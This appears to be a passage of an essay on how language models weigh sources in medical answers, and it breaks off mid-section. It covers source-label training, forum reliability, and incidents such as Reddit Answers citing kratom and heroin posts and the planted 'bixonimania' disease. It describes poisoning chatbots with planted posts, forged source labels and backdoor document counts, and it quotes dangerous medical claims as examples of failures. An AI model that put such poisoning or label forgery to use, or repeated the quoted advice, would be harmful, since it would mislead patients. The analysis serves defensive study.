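*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models using the names of real news outlets. Each model received two versions of the same news story, labelled with different outlets, and had to choose the one with the higher journalistic standards. Since the content was equivalent, a consistent choice had to come from the label. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other.

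Some of these preferences varied with the subject, as they should if a source's reliability depends on the kind of question. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the researchers attached its name to papers on health, but only 19% of the time when the papers were about computer vision.

Less reassuringly, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its X handle, apparently because it didn't recognise the handle as the same organisation. Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit the opposite mistake by using a name that resembles a respected one. For example, a model might give a site called "National Warfarin Advice Service" some of the weight it gives the NHS, even though none of the NHS's pharmacists work for the site.

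For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers also asked the models to choose between articles from the left, the centre and the right. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the choices. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) used a similar swap on 12 models working as agents. With its title and content unchanged, an item did better under a favoured source's name than under a disfavoured one's. The difference was statistically significant in at least one subject area for every model.

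So names do affect what models choose. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do so in proportion to the sources' reliability, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news site had given another figure, and asked it the question again. The site's figure was either the true answer or a third, half, double or triple the true answer. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined several earlier ratings.

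If Δ is how far the model's answer moves and R is the reliability of the site, the quantity of interest is

P(Δ₁ > Δ₂ | R₁ > R₂)

One measure of whether models take account of the source is the probability that a model moves further towards a claim when the more reliable of two sites makes it. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models scored close to one half, about what a model that ignored reliability would score. They relied about twice as much on a site's popularity as on its reliability, though not much on either. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims and away from false ones, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

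The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment had an easier task than those in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment. They saw sources such as a government registry and a username side by side, and could tell the difference from the words alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues named one news site at a time, so the model had to know something about that site's record. Together, the results suggest that a model may well favour the NHS over an anonymous commenter but treat a careful health magazine and a careless one almost alike, especially if the careless one is famous.

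Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source before reconsidering its answer, improved results in this experiment. The improvement was larger than the tiny gain in *ConflictScore*, perhaps because models that start near chance have more room to improve.

### False advice in a discharge note

Much of what a model reads has no source label, so writing style is the main clue to who wrote it. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) examines how models treat false medical claims in different kinds of text.

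The researchers tested the models on three collections of texts, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study. For the first, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. For the second, they selected 140 pieces of misinformation from public forums. The third consisted of short clinical scenarios, which physicians also checked. The models had to say whether each text contained anything medically wrong. The summary lists 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, lists nine leading models and over a million prompts.

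Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the misinformation from Reddit. The obvious explanation is the one in Reuters' 2026 headline, "Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate".

Clinical wording may explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* attributes the gap to rewording the "exact same claim" in clinical language, although according to the published descriptions of the three collections, the false claims in the discharge notes and on the forums were different. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which sounds like ordinary advice, while one forum claim was that garlic in the rectum boosts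 the immune system, which sounds absurd in any style. Popular myths have also been debunked for years, and a model may have learned those rebuttals in training.

The clinical scenarios are another reason for doubt, because physicians wrote them and the models still seldom accepted the false claims they contained. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, which did keep the underlying claim the same, rewriting a paragraph in technical language did not make the models easier to persuade. Perhaps a discharge note is persuasive more because the false sentence sits among a dozen true ones than because of its vocabulary.

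The study's best evidence on authority comes from prompts that changed only the framing of a claim. According to Science-Based Medicine, saying that a senior doctor endorsed the claim raised acceptance only from 32% to 35% across all the collections. Saying that many people supported it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight. That drop contrasts oddly with the repetition experiment, where a model may accept a claim because it has received two copies of it.

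Even if style explains only part of the gap, favouring clinical prose is a weakness. A clinical style would be good evidence if only careful clinicians could produce it, but anyone can easily produce it with a language model. The forum comment could be rewritten as "Concomitant use of *Hypericum perforatum* and warfarin was well tolerated over six months." This version gives the herb's Latin name and omits that only one man took it, but the evidence is just as weak as before.

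Hospitals face this problem even without an attacker. A tired doctor can put a mistake in a real discharge note, and a model that summarises the note may repeat the mistake to the patient. Source weighting would make this error harder to catch, because the note is genuine and its source is usually reliable.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. One medical model appeared to accept none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged over 45%, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably accept fewer. But the prompts asked the models to look for errors, which patients seldom do when they paste in a discharge note. Several models also endorsed forum claims that certain foods are equivalent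 to prescription anticoagulants such as warfarin. A patient who believed this might stop taking her tablets.

### Source labels in training

All these preferences arose from training that did not specify which sources to rely on. Developers could instead label each training document with its source, as Gao and colleagues did by putting the web domain before the text.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied a simple version of this question in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training small models on invented biographies and measuring how much of the information the models stored. Some biographies were useful, meaning that they appeared many times in training, and the rest were junk that rarely recurred. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored far less of the useful part, in the worst case about a twentieth as much. Adding a domain name to the useful documents recovered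 much of the loss. The models learned from the data that documents from that domain were worth storing, without anyone marking it as good.

The junk in this experiment was useless but not false, so the result concerns memory rather than trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested trust more directly in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2023). They fine-tuned models on statements that gave made-up aliases to famous people, for example that "xyz" means Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. They tagged each statement with one of two random strings, depending on whether it agreed with the answers.

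The researchers then trained the models on new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but without any questions about them. In later tests, the models' answers reflected the new statements tagged as reliable more than those tagged as unreliable. The models had learned from the earlier examples how much to absorb from each tag. Similarly, a model might absorb a new warning from a regulator more readily than a new forum claim if the regulator's earlier pages had agreed with reliable answers elsewhere in the training data.

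That last step is speculative because no real website is perfectly consistent, as the tags in the experiment were. The mechanism also depends on having correct answers to compare with, so an attacker could exploit it in the same way as they could exploit estimates anchored to clinical guidelines.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues gave every training document an identifier, then taught the model to name the relevant identifier when it answered. On invented biographies, a model with about a billion parameters could often name the right document, with little loss in general language ability, although this depended on training it on varied versions of each document. A model trained this way could identify a forum thread as the source of its answer about warfarin. But it wouldn't necessarily give the thread less weight,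 and the identifier is a prediction that can be wrong.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have reported training any of their released frontier models with source labels. They publish so little about their training data that this is weak evidence about what they do.

### Missing and forged labels

Labels let a model learn what forums say separately from what regulators say. But a patient's question arrives without a label, so the model has to average over the sources that might have produced the text:

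p(answer) = Σ p(source) × p(answer | source)

Suppose a model has learned that forum replies call the combination safe 70% of the time and official pages 2% of the time. These figures are invented. If the patient's casual wording suggests a forum with a probability of 80% and an official page with 20%, the prediction for "safe" is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 56%

With an official label in front of the question, it would be 2%. The model has learned something useful from the labels, but somebody still has to make it answer like the regulator, either by supplying the label or by training it further. Gao and colleagues did not study how their labels interact with post-training, so it isn't clear how much of the distinction would remain in a finished assistant.

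Training with labels may also make a model worse at working without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on text generated by formal grammars, where the label showed which kind of grammar had produced each document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden structure from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. Presumably they learned less about the clues in the text because the label already gave the answer. The same weakness could affect answers to an eight-word question about a herb and a drug, though results from artificial grammars may not carry over to ordinary language. The label-free final stage in Gao and colleagues' recipe may reduce the problem.

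A forged source label is worse than a missing one. Gao and colleagues found that adding a suitable web address before a prompt could improve their models' answers or make them less harmful. One helpful address was for a quiz site they had invented. The model had never trained on that site, so it must have been responding to the wording of the address.

A model's sensitivity to source labels is useful to a developer who controls the labels, but dangerous if an attacker controls them. A language model processes a source label as more text, so if a forum comment begins with "Source: NHS medicines information", the model may treat those words much as it would treat a label added by the system. A system can reduce the risk by taking the label from the address it fetched and keeping it separate from the page's own words. This stops the commenter from passing as the NHS, but he can still post on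 a site with a better reputation than his own.

### Filters and mixture weights

Developers already weight sources more crudely, by choosing what to train on and how often. If a corpus has several parts, training minimises

L = Σ w × L(part)

where w is the share of training that each part receives. A filter sets the weight of whatever it removes to zero.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a well-known early example. To find pages that people considered worthwhile, OpenAI collected those linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, which gave about eight million documents after cleaning. The warfarin comment would not have entered the training data this way, because OpenAI collected the linked pages and not Reddit's comments. A supplement company's page could have entered if a post linking to it had enough karma.

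GPT-3's developers gave different weights to whole collections of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that the model trained on its English Wikipedia collection about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. A Wikipedia passage therefore had nearly eight times the weight of a Common Crawl passage. Olmo 3's training data similarly repeats its best web pages up to seven times, but a classifier chooses those pages by their wording.

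These weights are easy to apply to trillions of tokens and need no labels when someone asks a question. But each weight applies to a whole collection, whatever the subject, and a developer can't change it for a particular answer after training. The weights also raise the influence of any mistake in a favoured source. If someone had slipped a false sentence about St John's wort into the Wikipedia snapshot used for GPT-3, the model would have trained on it three or four times.

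## Whether medical answers should leave forums out

The simplest source weight is zero. If an answer system gave forums a weight of zero on medical questions, "Took both for six months and was fine" would never reach the model, and neither would anything else that patients have posted about warfarin. The argument for doing this has three premises:

- Anonymous posts are less reliable than official sources on medical facts.
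- Answer systems can't separate the good posts from the bad ones.
- Better sources exist for the same questions.

If all three are true, leaving forums out protects patients from bad advice and has no downside for them. All three are close to true for drug interactions. They are much further from true when official sources have little information about a subject, or when a patient wants to know what a treatment is like.

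### How accurate forum advice is

*Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* (Knoepke, Slack and colleagues, 2018) examined two years of posts by people with implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. General advice, such as telling the surgeon about the device before an unrelated operation, was usually sound. Specific advice was often worse. Four of the six pieces of advice about procedures were inappropriate, and one member recommended vitamins from a particular website. Members tended to understate the risks of surgery on the device and overstate those of electric razors.

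*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compares the advice on two parenting forums with medical reference works and cites an earlier study of a diabetes forum for retired people.

| Forum | Advice judged sound | Advice judged wrong or unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator message board | 50% | 24% |
| BabyCenter | 54% | 16% |
| WhattoExpect | 47% | 6% |
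| Diabetes forum for retired people | 74% | 9% |

Much of the remaining advice on the parenting forums concerned natural remedies, and the reference works had too little evidence to judge it. Farrell, a librarian who checked all the advice alone, concluded that these forums are "not a major concern for the spread of misinformation". That conclusion is generous, because advice that nobody can check may still be harmful.

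Doctors don't always agree about which advice is bad. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016), eight doctors and nine other people rated 25 threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and the health site Patient on a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). About four in five ratings fell in the better half of the scale, though the researchers had picked the threads by hand. For a thread asking whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox, one doctor gave the replies 10 and another gave them 23.

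Even verified clinicians' forum replies can be rated below a chatbot's. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), health professionals rated only 22.1% of 195 replies by labelled physicians on r/AskDocs as good or very good, compared with 78.5% of answers from GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old.

The ratings measured overall quality, and the physicians' answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot wrote several paragraphs but did not include that number, and all the raters preferred its answer.

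In Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues' *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), four doctors rated the most upvoted physician's reply to each of 50 r/AskDocs questions. In nine of ten categories, at least 45% of their ratings were negative. Brevity probably doesn't fully explain this, because the doctors also marked the physicians down for accuracy more often than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers caution that the replies were examples of public posts, not a benchmark of physicians. Still, an answer system that can draw on official pages has little reason to prefer even a verified physician's quick reply on a well-documented question.

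So the evidence supports the claim that forums are less reliable on medical facts, but checking posts against reference works assumes that those works are correct. If a patient correctly noticed something before it appeared in the reference works, the post would be counted as wrong or impossible to check.

### Sorting good posts from bad

Votes are not a good way to find correct diagnoses. Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 300 Reddit posts with photographs of skin problems, and three dermatologists reviewed each post. In 31% of cases, the diagnosis in the most upvoted comment matched none of theirs. But all three dermatologists agreed in only 52.3% of cases, so many of the photographs probably didn't contain enough information for anyone to make a diagnosis.

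Moderators don't remove all the errors either. The two forums in that study asked members to report harmful advice but said that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". This rule is kind to members, but it would leave the honest warfarin comment in place.

A developer could train a program to recognise planted posts. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and ordinary posts to train it on, that poisoners would keep changing their methods, and that the program would sometimes discard honest posts because they mention a brand. It also wouldn't catch sincere mistakes.

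Checking each post against clinical guidelines would catch many of those. But if a guideline answers the patient's question, the system can use it and doesn't need the post. If no guideline covers the question, the system has nothing to check the post against. This is a good argument for leaving forums out of answers about medical facts, even if many of the posts are correct.

Guidelines can't confirm posts about experience, such as one patient's report that the blood tests were exhausting, and readers don't need them to. Knoepke and colleagues' results also suggest that sorting posts by the kind of claim they make would be easier than judging each author. A system could then apply the most caution to instructions to a particular patient about what to take or do.

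### When patients knew first

Some pages outside forums are no better as sources. Knoepke and colleagues cite a study of the websites of 262 hospitals that replace heart valves through a thin tube. All the sites described the procedure's benefits, but only 26% mentioned any risk. A patient deciding whether to have the procedure might learn more about its risks from a forum.

Official sources can also be late. In early 2020, health authorities said mild COVID-19 usually lasted about two weeks. People who were still ill months later compared symptoms online, and one of them, Elisa Perego, introduced the name "long COVID" on Twitter that May. The World Health Organization published a clinical definition in October 2021. Before then, a system that used only official sources might have told these patients that they should have recovered.

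Health authorities sometimes reverse their advice. In 2007 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommended graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity, for some patients with chronic fatigue syndrome. In 2021 it advised against such programmes. Patients had been reporting for years that the therapy made them worse, though some researchers still defend it.

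An online group for a rare disease may include more patients than any one doctor has treated. In 2011 the Mayo Clinic published a study of spontaneous coronary artery dissection, a tear in the wall of a heart artery. Patients who had met in an online community initiated the study.

These cases are easy to remember because the patients turned out to have a point. During the same pandemic, people in online groups exchanged doses of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that large trials later found didn't help against COVID-19. A system reading the posts at the time would have had trouble telling which group was right.

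Researchers in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects, have studied this problem more systematically. According to the review *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals*, most of 14 studies found signs of a drug safety problem on social media between three months and nine years before regulators acted. Specialised health forums were the most useful, since they contain more patient experiences and fewer irrelevant posts.

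However, the review covered problems that regulators eventually acted on. Researchers who know which side effect to look for can often find early posts about it. Finding those posts doesn't show how many equally convincing ones described side effects that the drug didn't cause.

Researchers on the WEB-RADR project tested Twitter and Facebook as sources for detecting adverse drug events and concluded that the method "performs poorly and cannot be recommended at the expense of other pharmacovigilance activities". Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, object that such verdicts rest on case studies, whose results may depend on the drugs and methods the researchers chose.

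Their own review covers 60 studies in 73 publications. Social media generally showed similar patterns of side effects to other sources, often with fewer serious ones. They classified 12 of the publications as finding side effects earlier on social media than in the comparison source. They didn't grade the quality of the studies, and only three of the 60 used Reddit. They also excluded natural remedies and studies mainly about drug interactions, so the review has no evidence about St John's wort and warfarin.

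A more recent example is an analysis of more than 400,000 Reddit posts about semaglutide and tirzepatide, drugs for diabetes and weight loss, which Penn Engineering describes in *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 43.5% of the 67,008 users reported at least one side effect, mostly digestive, which fits the results of clinical trials. Almost 4% of those with side effects, or over 1,000 people, described menstrual changes, a side effect that researchers had not studied well.

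The Penn researchers caution that their study can't establish cause and effect, according to CP24's *Thousands are sharing side effects of weight-loss drugs doctors may miss* (2026). Rapid weight loss can itself disturb menstruation, and people with an unexpected symptom may be more likely to post. But whether the drugs affect menstruation was worth asking, and *Comparative Gynecological Safety of the Dual GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Tirzepatide*, a formal safety analysis, reports that the question arose partly from patient communities.

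The Penn team learned this by counting reports across tens of thousands of people, which an answer system that retrieves a single thread can't do. But a woman whose periods have changed could still learn from such a system that other users of the drug describe the same change, that nobody has shown the drug to cause it, and that she should mention it to her doctor. If the system excluded forums, she might learn only that the official list of side effects doesn't include her symptom.

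### What happened when researchers blocked eight sites

Zhang and colleagues tested excluding some sites from the sources of Co-STORM, one of the research agents that their planted posts had misled. They ran the same 176 questions with and without Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The researchers also measured how much the sources differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 meant identical texts.

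| Average per question | All sites allowed | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

One interpretation is that excluding forums barely lowers answer quality. The quality score fell by 0.04, or 1% of the range between the worst and best possible scores. The agent didn't search for pages to replace the missing ones, so a system that did might see a smaller drop.

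The researchers nevertheless say that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", and they doubt their own measures. The quality score mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so a fluent report can score highly whatever its sources. The diversity measure only partly captures the difference between a patient's informal, first-person account and an official page. If so, the changes were small because the measures barely detect what forums contribute.

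The doubts about the measures are justified, but they leave the size of the loss unknown and don't show that it was large. A bigger problem for medical answers is that neither measure covers accuracy, so blocking could have made the reports more or less accurate without changing either score much. Only two of the 11 topics concerned health, both about supplements, and the agents had found few recurring forum pages on those.

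The list of sites also defines forums poorly. Excluding those sites would keep Mumsnet, the defibrillator message board and the comments under any blog, but remove Wikipedia articles and hospitals' YouTube videos. To exclude forums properly, a system would have to recognise user-generated content wherever it appears.

### Experience without medical authority

A system can take a position between blocking forums and treating them like any other source. It can use forum posts as evidence of what people have experienced, and tell the reader who wrote them, without letting them settle questions of dose, interaction or diagnosis. A post's weight then depends on the claim it supports.

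The system must take its answer to "Can I take St John's wort with warfarin?" from the NHS or a similar source. It should say no, explain that the herb can make warfarin less effective, and tell anyone already taking both to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping either. If it mentions the forum at all, it should say that one anonymous person reported feeling fine and that nobody can feel a fall in the level of warfarin. It should give the same answer even if the forum has eight such comments.

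Forum posts are much more useful for answering "What does starting warfarin feel like?" An official page can explain that a new patient needs frequent blood tests while the doctor adjusts the dose, but patients can describe how tiring the appointments were, how they arranged them around work, and how nervous they felt about every bruise. The answer should present these as individual accounts, because restating them as general claims would hide how little evidence there is.

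Official sources have a role even when the question is about patients' experiences. Suppose a patient on warfarin writes, "My stools went black in the first week, but it settled down." This may be true, but black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the answer repeats the post as a normal part of life on warfarin, a reader with the same symptom may wait instead of getting urgent help. The system therefore has to check such accounts against official sources for medical implications before repeating them.

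Attribution also doesn't stop poisoning. Zhang and colleagues planted a personal story in their supplement experiment, so a system that accepts personal stories would have accepted it too. An answer such as "one forum user switched to this product and had more energy" correctly attributes the claim but still advertises the product. A sensible further rule would be that the system can't use a forum post to introduce a medicine or supplement that the patient hasn't asked about.

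### Working out what the patient is asking

All this depends on the system identifying the kind of question correctly, and the wording can be misleading. Someone who asks "Has anyone taken St John's wort with warfarin?" is literally asking for experiences, but probably wants to know whether the combination is safe. Someone who asks what starting warfarin feels like may be curious, or may already feel dizzy and want to know whether to worry.

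Real patients often ask in this indirect way. In *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, Spivey describes Duke University research on 11,000 health conversations with chatbots. Patients often asked emotional or leading questions, and some assumed a diagnosis or choice of drug that may have been wrong. Ayman Ali, a surgical resident who works on the project, says doctors "read between the lines" to find out what a patient is really asking.

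*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models correct false assumptions in medical questions, using 1,103 questions from r/AskDocs to which a clinician had responded with such a correction instead of simply answering. In an example modelled on these posts, a woman with diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. The toe needs to be examined urgently, so instructions for removing the splinter would be dangerous.

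The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and recorded how often a model corrected at least one false assumption and how often it went on to give the requested information anyway.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the requested information anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
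| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

These models, which newer ones have since replaced, usually noticed the problem but still answered the question as the patient had put it most of the time. Retrieving medical passages for GPT-5 did not solve this. It lowered the second figure only to 67%, and it also made the model correct fewer assumptions.

The clinicians' replies in this study came from the same forum whose physicians scored poorly in the rating studies. Those low scores may be partly because a reply that declines to answer a dangerous question looks incomplete to a grader. Excluding forums would also discard some excellent medical judgement, even if a system has trouble finding it.

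Since a system will sometimes misread a question, it should consider which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that the patient needs a medical fact, D the harm of treating such a question as one about experience, and d the smaller harm of the opposite mistake. The system should treat the question as factual when

p × D > (1 − p) × d

which means whenever p is greater than d / (D + d). If the dangerous mistake is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Almost every question about a medicine would pass it, and patients would hardly ever get the experiences they asked for.

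The system can avoid much of this loss by giving the official advice first and the experiences afterwards. This suits the question about starting warfarin, but it is riskier when the experiences contradict the advice. Physicians reviewed ten of GPT-5's corrections and found that three took up no more than 5% of the answer, with the information the patient wanted filling the rest. An answer to "Has anyone taken St John's wort with warfarin?" could go wrong in the same way, with one sentence of warning followed by five reassuring stories. For that question, the system should give the warning and leave out the stories, even though the patient asked for them.

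## Medical answers that rested on weak sources

Widely used products have already given dangerous medical answers, and journalists and researchers have traced some of those answers to their sources. Giving forums less weight would have prevented fewer of the traced errors than one might expect.

A bad answer alone isn't enough to identify its source. The best evidence is a link in the answer to a page where somebody has found the same bad advice. An invented detail that exists only in planted text is nearly as good. A link that nobody has compared with the answer is weaker, because systems often cite pages without repeating their claims, as Liu and colleagues found with their planted articles. If only a screenshot of the answer survives, readers can only guess at its source.

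### Kratom and heroin on Reddit Answers

In October 2025, Reddit was showing links to Reddit Answers, which Goyal and colleagues later audited, beneath posts in forums including r/familymedicine. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces the account of a healthcare worker who tested the feature in that forum. A link to information on treating chronic pain appeared under the worker's post. The first Reddit post cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, an unregulated plant product with opioid-like effects that is illegal in some US states.

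The tester also asked about the medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another linked to a post whose writer claimed that heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain, and encouraged readers to take it instead of their prescribed medicines.

The source of these answers is almost certain because the tester followed the links and described the posts. How often other people received similar answers is unknown. The OECD's *Reddit AI Chatbot Recommends Dangerous Drug Use*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, doesn't add independent confirmation because an AI system generated its text.

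Neither question fell into a data void. Health authorities have written a great deal about chronic pain, and heroin has an accepted medical use in Britain, where doctors prescribe it for severe pain as diamorphine. A good answer to the tester's second question could have started with that use, but Reddit Answers was unlikely to start there because it searches only Reddit.

Giving forums less weight can't fix Reddit Answers, which has no other sources, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Reddit could add official sources, favour verified clinicians, or decline to answer medical questions. An administrator announced a different remedy: "We've made some changes to where Answers appears based on this feedback."

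Placement was part of the problem because readers could easily mistake an answer shown under a post in r/familymedicine for advice that the forum endorsed, and its moderators could not switch the feature off. But moving the link does not address the kratom post, which could still mislead someone who opened Reddit Answers directly. The moderators kept a notice at the top of the forum telling members to disregard anything the feature produced.

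### Cancer advice in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of Google's AI Overviews on health. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods (Stuff, 2026). Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying (Health Tech World, *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). People with this cancer often lose weight because they digest food poorly, and they need the calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery.

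Another overview listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). The Pap test screens for cervical cancer, so a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer might take a normal result as a reason not to see a doctor. The mental health charity Mind said some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice". The Guardian also found overviews that listed normal ranges for liver blood tests with little context, which could lead someone with serious liver disease to think they were healthy.

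The reports show what these overviews said much more clearly than which sources they used. The advice about fat may have come from a sound page about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas for which doctors often recommend eating less fat. This is a guess, but if it is right, the system applied good advice to the wrong disease, and no weighting of sources would have prevented the error.

Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* reports Google's argument that AI Overviews link to reputable sources and are broadly accurate. If the sources behind the bad examples were reputable, the mistakes probably arose when the system interpreted them.

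The company also said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages from web pages that Google has long shown above its results. A patient can't learn from that comparison how often either is wrong. A featured snippet shows the page's own words, so a reader has a better chance of noticing that the passage is about a different disease.

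Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. When the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, ran the same search several times, the overview changed and used different sources each time. Someone who tries to check a screenshot may therefore not find the wrong answer or the page it drew on.

Doctors treated a man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT, but nobody has identified a patient who followed the advice on pancreatic cancer. The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from such answers leaves no record outside the platform, that users have no way to report it, and that independent researchers can't measure it.

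Google eventually turned off AI Overviews for certain medical searches, including some about the normal range for liver tests. This in effect gave every source a weight of zero and left people with the ordinary results. It is a safe response to a known error, but someone has to find the error first. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, another Guardian report, criticizes Google for giving too little prominence to its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

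### A disease with made-up patients

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. Her team invented bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She describes the experiment in an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

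The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the papers followed on 26 April and 6 May.

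Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". A specialist would also notice that it assigns participants skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI, and that its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red.

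In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Someone who just had sore eyes was much less likely to receive the diagnosis. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

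She attributes the result to training on text from Common Crawl. That probably doesn't explain the first answers, which appeared within about six weeks of the first blog post, because developers usually take months to collect text, train a model and release it. Four documents are also far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant even a simple backdoor. Retrieval is more plausible, particularly for Copilot, which can search the web with Bing. Later models may well have been trained on the planted text too.

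Gemini's answer is good evidence that the planted text reached it by one route or the other, because nobody would guess a link to blue light from the name "bixonimania". The evidence would be weaker if the question had already mentioned blue light. The blog posts may have been enough to produce most of the April answers, since one paper appeared only in the last days of that month and the other in May. Osmanovic Thunström had expected both the blogs and the preprints to fail.

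Other researchers then cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed *Cureus* article that described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing chatbot answers from before and after the article was published.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the paper it had posted nearly two years earlier under the names of three nonexistent authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. Several chatbots began to describe the disease as fake. Their developers may not have changed anything, since a search for "bixonimania" now returned the news coverage.

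### Clinics that sell stem cells

Chatbots' answers about stem cell treatments drew on businesses with something to sell. Jeremy Snyder and his colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?", and similar questions about cerebral palsy. Stem cells can develop into other types of cell, and researchers are studying them as treatments. Clinics in several countries already sell these treatments, but according to Snyder, much more research is needed to confirm any benefit for these conditions.

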